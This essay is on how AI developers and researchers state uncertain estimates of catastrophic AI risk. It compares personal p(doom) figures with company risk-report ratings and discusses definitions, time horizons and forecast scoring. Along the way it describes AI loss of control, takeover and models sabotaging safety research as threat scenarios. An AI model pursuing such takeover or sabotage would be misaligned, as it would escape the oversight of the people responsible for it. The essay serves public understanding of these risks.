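# How AI developers should state uncertain estimates of catastrophic risk to the public

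## Two ways AI companies speak about catastrophe

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of their leaders and researchers believe that AI could kill a large part of humanity, and they describe the danger to the public in two ways. In interviews and on social media, they give personal odds of catastrophe, such as "25%" or "over 10%". In official risk assessments written for their employers, they rate the danger from the company's own models with words such as "low" or "very low". In September 2026, one Anthropic researcher did both in a single exchange that reached an unusually large audience.

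### The resignation and the reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp what was at stake, and Anthropic's staff of grasping it but racing ahead anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

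Coxon gave few details. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he produced no documents and named no project that anyone could shut down. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what the race would push the company to do later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), answered the same day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company sincerely believed the technology might wipe out humanity, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track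 to have one. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes these remarks along with his qualification, "I think the risk from present models is low", for which he cited the company's latest risk report. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Two other safety researchers at Anthropic backed Coxon's account. Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity, said that concern rises with seniority inside the companies. Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate".

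By the afternoon of September 10, the resignation post had more than 150 million views, by Forlini's count. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made nearly the same complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference more to timing than to the argument. American opinion had turned against data centers over the preceding months, and people tend to find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, an effect that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the number of views is not evidence of how large the risk is.

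Politicians still reacted within two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for fellow senators. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for a multinational treaty on AI, Gaydio reported. The letter came within a day of Hubinger's comments and cited them, although Hubinger had begun with "I personally think".

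According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, most commentators saw Hubinger's post as either a "communications gaffe" or calculated fear marketing a few weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was inclined to see at least some of the messaging as marketing. Coxon had denied in advance that it was marketing. Axios found neither explanation convincing, because similar figures had circulated for years. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

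Both readings are about Hubinger's motives, but a worried reader would first want to know what "over 10%" meant and what supports it. The exchange offered little on either question. GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger had not explained how AI systems would wipe people out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* urged readers to take the warnings seriously while calling them "impossible to validate or appraise".

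### The official ratings

Anthropic also publishes official risk reports, in which it assesses the catastrophic risk from its own models and safeguards. It expects to issue one every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This is a wider class of events than the one Hubinger named.

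Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first such report under the company's current policy, grades four dangers. It rates the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, such as secretly corrupting safety research, "very low but not negligible". It gives the same grade to the risk that individuals or small groups use the models to obtain familiar kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It rates the risk from automated research, which could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between nations, "very low". It grades the danger of new kinds of weapon in the hands of better-funded groups as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

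The summary table gives no numbers for these grades, so readers cannot tell from the grade whether "very low" is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic does give a relative figure when it explains why sabotage matters. It prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but does not state the initial likelihood in that passage. An increase of half could be from one in a million to one and a half in a million, or from 10% to 15%.

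Outsiders can still examine the argument behind a grade. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" grade for risk from automated research. It is harder to judge how far off the grade might be when nobody has defined "very low".

In August, less than four weeks before Coxon resigned, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims that their makers would reject) from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Hubinger cited this rating in his post. He was already familiar with the company's official wording. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models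 of summer 2025, lists him as one of its two internal reviewers.

### How one company can say both

How can people at one company call the risk "low" and also put the chance of human extinction at over 10%? What should a reader conclude?

Hubinger's answer is that the two statements are about different models, which makes them logically consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher sees a 0.1% chance that existing models lead to extinction and an 11% chance that later ones do so within ten years. The total is about 11%, which is "over 10%", and many people would call the 0.1% from existing models low.

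The answer has a drawback, though. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August rating for misalignment covers present models only. It includes one powerful model that Anthropic keeps for internal use and the harm that today's models could do by corrupting their successors, but it doesn't project the risk from future models themselves. The official rating therefore excludes the systems that most worry Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, who gave the public a personal figure for them.

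The August document and Hubinger also use different quantities. According to thezvi, "risk" in the document means expected catastrophic harm, or the badness of each outcome weighted by its probability. Hubinger's figure is only a probability. A "low" risk in the document could therefore be a tiny chance of something immense or a larger chance of something less bad.

Coxon had a less charitable explanation for the gap. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their phrasing for the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Marks's remark about seniority suggests the same. The impressions of two insiders are weak evidence of what their colleagues believe, and Hubinger said both things openly on the same day, which makes it less likely that the company was hiding one of them. But the suspicion is hard to dismiss while "low" has no published meaning, because a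 company could use the word whether it had softened its rating or reported it honestly.

Few casual readers will have worked through any of this. Fox Business and PinkNews both put the 10% in the headline and the sentence about present models only in the body.

### The ideas behind the numbers

Hubinger was describing loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Extinction is one possible result. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished the two when he wrote that same week that he expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could die if that happened. The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, does not separate them, and Axios notes that "doom" also covers deliberate misuse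 of AI. Because there is no agreed definition of the catastrophe, two people can give the same p(doom) and have different events in mind.

The "p" is a degree of belief. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Someone who says 10% is saying that they expect the event about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten.

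Some people who work on AI risk deliberately adopted the habit of stating rough probabilities. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the funder Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk for "rough subjective probabilities". It preferred even these to words like "plausible" and "unlikely", and wanted only a loose sense of where each reviewer stood. People outside the field interpret the same numbers differently. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but hardly anyone would board an aircraft if the manufacturer's head of safety quoted those odds.

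Likelihood is the probability of an event, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence for a finding and how much experts agree on it. Anthropic's August rating shows how easily the two are confused. According to thezvi, the company thought its arguments still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less sure of them.

The terms "calibrated language" and "calibration" also sound alike but mean different things. Calibrated language is a fixed vocabulary in which each likelihood or confidence word has a published meaning, such as the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance each, about one in ten of them happens. A company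 could publish a table of defined words and still be badly calibrated, and a forecaster with an excellent record could use words that nobody else can interpret.

A public statement about catastrophic risk should give readers roughly the estimate that the speaker holds. Other people should be able to check the statement, and the speaker should be able to revise it when the evidence changes. Hubinger's "over 10%" is less precise than it looks, because it could mean 11% or 90%, and he did not say what would raise or lower his estimate. Anthropic has revised its "low" estimate once and gave a reason, but it put no number on either the old or the new wording, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the estimate changed.

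## The event a risk estimate refers to

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave two probabilities for what might happen within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He put 20% on most humans dying and 46% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in some way. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If someone had asked Christiano for his p(doom), he could honestly have given either number. The second is more than double the first because it also covers futures where most people survive.

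### What an estimate has to name

Other people on the same page also said 20%. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave roughly that figure when an interviewer asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio put the chance of things turning out catastrophic at "around, like, 20 percent" and gave no date. These figures and Christiano's 20% refer to different outcomes, so it would make no sense to average them or call them agreement. Survey answers can also refer to different outcomes. In 2022, 48% of 738 attendees of two AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and each respondent had to decide what besides extinction was bad enough to count.

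An estimate also needs a time horizon, the period within which the event would have to happen. Krakovna's horizon ran to 2100. Christiano's starts only when powerful AI exists, so his 20% would be the same whether he expected that in 2027 or 2090. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, put the chance of AI wiping everyone out at 50% "given an undefined time period", so nobody can ever say that the deadline for his estimate has passed.

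A risk estimate can also depend on conditions. Anthropic's February risk report gives two conditional estimates for serious sabotage by AI models. Anthropic would consider it "very unlikely" if the models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people reviewed what they did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. A reader who saw only one of these estimates would badly misunderstand the company's view.

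The meaning of an estimate also depends on whose systems it covers and whether they exist yet. Anthropic's reports cover only its own models, while Hubinger's "over 10%" was about AI from any developer. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That finding and Anthropic's "low" rating apply only to present systems.

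Anthropic also distinguishes "marginal" from "absolute" risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 5.2% risk, but would face 5% without Anthropic and 2% if every developer worked as Anthropic does. Anthropic's marginal risk is then 0.2 percentage points and its absolute risk is 2%. Neither is the 5.2% risk that an ordinary person faces.

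### What AI leaders have said

Most public statements by AI leaders leave out nearly all of this. The table below classifies some of the best-known ones by outcome, time horizon and condition. Amodei's words come from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, collected the remarks by Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from a podcast. The statements by Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, come from Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Wells's account of his public lectures in Toronto, *Driverless* (2026), and the transcript of Patel's interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

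| Speaker and date | Words | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Undefined | None | None | Axios |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | Undefined | None | None | Future of Life Institute |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | "more than 50 percent" | "Existential threat", in an editor's brackets | None | None | If Anyone Builds It |
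| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" | Human extinction | None | None | Semafor |
| Sam Altman, September 2026 | "we are just sailing in unknown waters" | None | None | None | Axios |
| Sundar Pichai, 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | "p(doom) scenarios" | None | Perhaps that people do not respond | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | "it could also be terribly destructive" | Undefined | None | None | Future of Life Institute |
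| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "Very near term" | None | Semafor |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" | Permanent loss of control | None | Superintelligence without "more robust alignment" | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, November 9, 2026 | "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" | Takeover, which he defined | Three years | None; "something like a coin flip" at full speed | Wells |
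| Paul Christiano, November 16, 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" | Takeover | One year | None; "significantly more" than 10% at full speed | Patel |

None of these speakers limited their remarks to one company's systems or distinguished added risk from total risk. Only Christiano gave a time horizon, and only he explained what outcome he meant. He told the Toronto audience that in a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do today. He said anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This amounts to loss of control, which doesn't require anyone to die, although Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would.

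Altman and Hassabis gave no probability in the remarks quoted here. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and wrote in 2025 that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". He may have become less worried, or the two remarks may be about different parts of the future.

### How the event changes in retelling

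Amodei gave his 25% on stage, after Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, and added that there was a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. He was probably speaking loosely, and he did not say that the 25% referred to extinction.

Reporters supplied different definitions of the event behind Amodei's 25% estimate. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", which made the 25% look like Amodei's estimate of that outcome. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* says he estimated the chance of a "society-ending disaster". In the headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, the figure refers to job losses and security risks, but by the end of the article it refers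 to the chance of "AI dooming us all". Amodei discussed job losses in that interview as a separate forecast.

The vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether he has changed his mind. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as seeing a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". If "go wrong" and "really, really badly" describe the same event, he had become somewhat more worried by 2025. If the later phrase describes something worse, comparing the two estimates understates how much more worried he had become.

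Musk gave a "10-20% chance AI goes bad". Axios's June 2025 column described this as a risk "as high as 20%" that AI could "destroy the world", and in September 2026 Axios put his p(doom) at "around 20%". These versions omit the lower end of his range and make the outcome more drastic. Something similar may have happened to Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Axios reports it as the chance of extinction, but JLW Newsletter (2026) quotes him as telling the BBC that it was the chance of AI "taking over", and gives a 30-year horizon. The newsletter is a weak source for either detail, but a takeover that people survive would be a different event from extinction.

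Christiano was more careful, but reports of what he said still lost some of his meaning. Constantin (2026) quoted him accurately, but under an inaccurate headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano had said "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which would also be true of an estimate of 6%, since the midpoint is 5.5%, or a little over 3% on a ratio scale. His "over the next year" meant the twelve months from November 2026, whereas "next year" in a headline could mean 2027. The headline also identified him by his board seat, though Constantin reported in the article that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. Wells subtitled his account of the lectures "AI will probably kill most of us", which goes further than the opening remarks he quotes. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death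 for most people in the room, but the most likely of many possible causes can still have a probability well under half.

Hubinger specified human extinction "within the next decade", which would run to September 2036. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", or roughly 2030. Axios opened its story by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", which cut Hubinger's horizon by more than half. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, wrongly attributes Hubinger's later deadline to Coxon, the researcher who quit.

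In a PBS broadcast carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar also attributed the estimate to a group, paraphrasing Hubinger as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about the number. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* both pointed out that the estimate was his own and not the company's.

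Clear wording doesn't guarantee accurate reporting, but a reader who doubts the headlines about Hubinger can check his post to see what he said. Looking up Amodei's original words, "really, really badly", wouldn't tell a reader which outcome he meant.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Official documents use the term "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic reserves it for the most severe harms, calls this the term's "plain meaning" and expressly declines to adopt any definition from law. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists routes to such harm, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction,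 cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

An accident that killed 51 people would pass California's threshold for deaths, while human extinction would kill more than a hundred million times as many. The same models and evidence can easily support a rating of "very low" for the kind of event Anthropic describes and a considerably higher rating for the kind California describes.

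Any numerical threshold is partly arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and legislators later halved it. The change made a qualifying event more likely without making any AI system more dangerous. Still, people can agree much more easily on whether an accident killed more than 50 people than on whether it was, in Anthropic's phrase, a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's definition is vague about likelihood, though, because it doesn't specify what probability counts as "material".

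Anthropic uses both approaches. In a policy framework published in June 2026, four months after the risk report, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. Using both is defensible, because a court needs a definition it can apply, while a company deciding which dangers to prioritize may want to concentrate on the worst ones. Anthropic also says that it handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. But a reader who learns the term "catastrophic risk" from the framework and then opens the risk report will think "very low" covers many accidents that the company was not rating.

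### How "very low" now can become over 10% in a decade

Different time horizons alone can explain a large gap between a company's official rating and an employee's personal estimate. Suppose that each of Anthropic's risk reports covers the half-year until the next one, and that the chance of human extinction from AI is 1 in 10,000 in the first half-year. Suppose also that this chance grows by 35% every half-year as the models become more capable, doubling about every fourteen months. These figures are illustrative, and nobody at Anthropic has proposed them.

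The chance in half-year number *k* is then 0.0001 × 1.35^(*k*−1), provided that the catastrophe has not already happened. The chance that it happens at some point in ten years is 1 minus the product of the chances of getting safely through each of the twenty half-years, or about 11%.

| Time elapsed | Chance in the latest half-year | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
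| 2 years | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 4 years | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| 6 years | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 8 years | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 11% |

A company that called the risk "very low" in its first report and an employee who said "over 10% within the next decade" could therefore hold the same view. About 70% of the risk falls in the last two years of the decade. Carelessly changing the time horizon can also badly distort an estimate. A reporter who kept the 11% but changed the deadline from ten years to four would overstate this person's estimate for that period nearly fortyfold.

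The ten-year total depends heavily on the growth rate. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 per half-year, the total would be 0.2%. If it grew by 25% each half-year, the total would be about 3%, and at 45% it would be about 32%. Two people with very different ten-year figures could therefore disagree mostly about how fast the risk will grow.

The two statements can be consistent, but that doesn't prove they are. If Hubinger had published a year-by-year estimate, people could compare it with Anthropic's later reports. On the path in the table, the risk in a single half-year is 90 times its starting level by the end of the eighth year, so a company that still used the same word for it would need to explain why.

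### Conditional estimates and the trouble with a single number

Any growth in the risk would depend partly on what people do about it. Christiano took this into account in November, when he told his Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped that the true chance was lower because governments would sharply slow development.

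An unconditional estimate equals the chance of full-speed development times the risk at full speed, plus the chance of a slowdown times the risk after a slowdown. If we read Christiano's coin flip as a 50% risk at full speed, and assume for illustration a 20% risk after a slowdown, someone who gives full speed a 40% chance would put the overall risk at 32%. If governments became more serious and this person lowered the chance of full speed to 10%, their overall estimate would fall to 23%, although they had learned nothing new about AI.

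When a speaker states the conditions, others can also check whether the numbers are consistent. Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Under roughly the same condition, he put the risk of takeover at significantly more than 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think that the chance of takeover within the year is well over 30% if superintelligence arrives in that time. That fits what he wrote in September about losing control of superintelligence. A listener who heard only the "1/3" might mistake it for the chance of takeover.

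*If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom), calling it "defeatist" to give one probability instead of several that each assume a different response from society. A person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 30% whatever governments do. Another thinks that a worldwide halt would remove the risk, that a race would bring it to 50%, and that the chance of a race is 60% and of a halt 40%. Both have a p(doom) of 30%, but only the second thinks a halt would help. The book warns that if the public hears only the totals and assumes that nothing can be done, the prediction could help to fulfil itself.

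They want the field shut down, so it suits them to stress that disaster is avoidable, but their argument does not depend on that aim. Someone who thought a halt would be useless or harmful would have just as much reason to want the numbers separated. The single total is still useful to people planning their own lives, who want to know what will probably happen, including what governments will probably do. A speaker can give them the total and also say how much of it depends on a race.

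Pichai came close to making this distinction without using numbers. He called the underlying risk "pretty high" but was optimistic about the outcome because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. By that reasoning, his p(doom) could be low only because he expects other people to be alarmed. A listener who heard only the optimism might conclude that no action was needed.

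## What the probability means and whether it can be checked

A speaker who states the outcome, time horizon and conditions still has to explain where the number comes from. Geoffrey Hinton has done this for his own estimate of 10% to 20%. He told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reported. He called his range a "wild guess" in an interview described in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, though he thought nearly every expert would put the chance of AI taking control above 1% and below 99%.

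Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. According to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, Hinton replied in the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything, but wanted people to know that something extremely serious could happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. That comparison works only if 10% is a roughly correct estimate and not just a way of saying "serious", because people get into cars every day knowing that a crash is possible, and they would refuse this one because 10% is so high.

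*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that risk scientists call a degree of belief like Hinton's a subjective probability. Hinton may sincerely believe his 10% estimate, but his sincerity doesn't establish whether anyone else should rely on it.

### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a more careful case than Huang's. They object to governments basing policy on AI extinction forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using the forecasts privately. In their view, a government that limits what people may do, for instance by restricting open releases of AI models, owes those people a justification, and a probability estimate is not enough by itself. A forecaster could justify an estimate to a skeptic with past cases,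 a theory or a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for AI extinction.

An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the past records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgment, but for car insurance the choice might shift the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro, a forecaster could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

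Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference between AI and politics is one of degree, and their critics start from that concession. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still have to judge how likely a crisis is to turn nuclear, and they would be foolish to refuse because there is so little precedent. They can still make an estimate, though a rough one. This answers people who think no estimate is possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a rough estimate here may mean anything from 0.01% to 30%, and the right policy at one end of that range is very different from the right policy at the other.

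A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to rarer, larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but they start from shaky assumptions about the brain, and the result doesn't show how likely loss of control is.

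A theory can arguably be useful without covering the whole path to extinction, because a good model of one step still narrows the estimate of the total risk. However, one reader of the essay pointed out that AI lacks a baseline that astronomers have for asteroids. An asteroid's path does not depend on what people do, so astronomers can first work out the risk if nobody acts and then consider how to deflect it. AI has no such baseline because the companies that make it more capable also try to make it controllable as part of ordinary product development. The best available substitute is a set of conditional estimates, each with its own assumption about what people do.

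The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Someone who has called many elections correctly has earned some trust about elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that nobody would believe this person if they announced that aliens will land within a year. They think that success on other questions likewise doesn't justify trust in extinction forecasts, and call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

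Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. Who should carry it is a political question, and someone could instead hold that developers must first prove their products safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk. Another reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is fair, and it applies to anyone who doubts other people's forecasts but not their own.

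### What people say instead of a number

People who refuse to give a number still have to say how worried they are. On January 28, 2022, Joe Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". That day, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, was 45%. It rose to 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Readers of the forecasts could see the danger growing, whereas "distinct possibility" would have been true at both 45% and 70%.

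Narayanan and Kapoor use vague words too. They want policies that would help even if the risk from AI is "negligible", without saying how small that is. But when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. So they have a rough figure in mind, about 0.015% or one in 6,700, which tells readers more about their view than "negligible" does.

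Khan's remark also supports their side, because she took 15% as reassuring, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer a blunt statement in words. The IPCC takes a middle position by setting rules for when its authors may attach a probability to a finding.

Still, numbers have the clear advantage of exposing disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites one of the largest surveys of the field, in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the survey had asked whether extinction was "possible", most of them could have given the same answer. The spread is embarrassing for the field, but the public is better off knowing about it.

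### How to score a forecaster

Over many forecasts, a forecaster's record can be measured quite precisely. Calibration is one part of it. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts the whole record into one figure. For *N* forecasts it is

(1/*N*) × the sum of (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a perfect record scores 0. Suppose four people forecast the same ten events, and exactly one of the events happens.

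| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.250 |
| 1% for every event | 0.098 |
| 10% for every event | 0.090 |
| 60% for the event that happened, 5% for each of the others | 0.018 |

The person who said 10% every time was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which event would happen, and scored far worse than the person in the last row, who did have an idea. The rule also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The logarithmic score, another common rule, also rewards honesty but penalizes overconfidence more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

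Researchers use scores like these to identify superforecasters, the small group of people who keep outperforming others in forecasting tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that these scores measure performance on questions designed to be clear-cut, which real problems usually aren't.

### Why a single catastrophe defeats the score

Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives the decade, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001. The second score is better, but both forecasters thought survival was likely, so the result is weak evidence of who was right. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

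A decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about which of two forecasters is right, if one put the risk for that decade at 10% and the other at 1%. A quiet decade had a 90% chance according to the first and a 99% chance according to the second. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, which states how much evidence should change a belief, the observer should now believe the 10% forecaster with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. If both repeated their forecasts every ten years, it would take about 31 quiet decades to bring that probability below 5%.

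Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence if most of the danger comes late. On the illustrative path in the previous section, where the risk grows by 35% every half-year and reaches 11% over the decade, the cumulative risk after eight years is only 3.4%. After eight years without a catastrophe, an observer who began by thinking that path and no risk at all were equally likely would still give the path a 49% chance. So a company can't cite several such years as good evidence that Hubinger's "over 10% within the next decade" was too high.

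Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record on other questions cannot show who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it exactly, and the other does too, except that he never says less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under Brier's, for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

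Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of chance variation to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Large exaggerations can be detected with even fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters. If those estimates were right, about three of the disasters should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. If none happened, we could reasonably suspect that the true chances were far lower. The essay is therefore wrong to call this kind of error "empirically undetectable" in general, but the phrase is right in practice for extinction, because nobody can collect 300 separate tests of it.

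### What the Space Shuttle record could settle

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to show which of two very different risk estimates was closer. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating it, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003.

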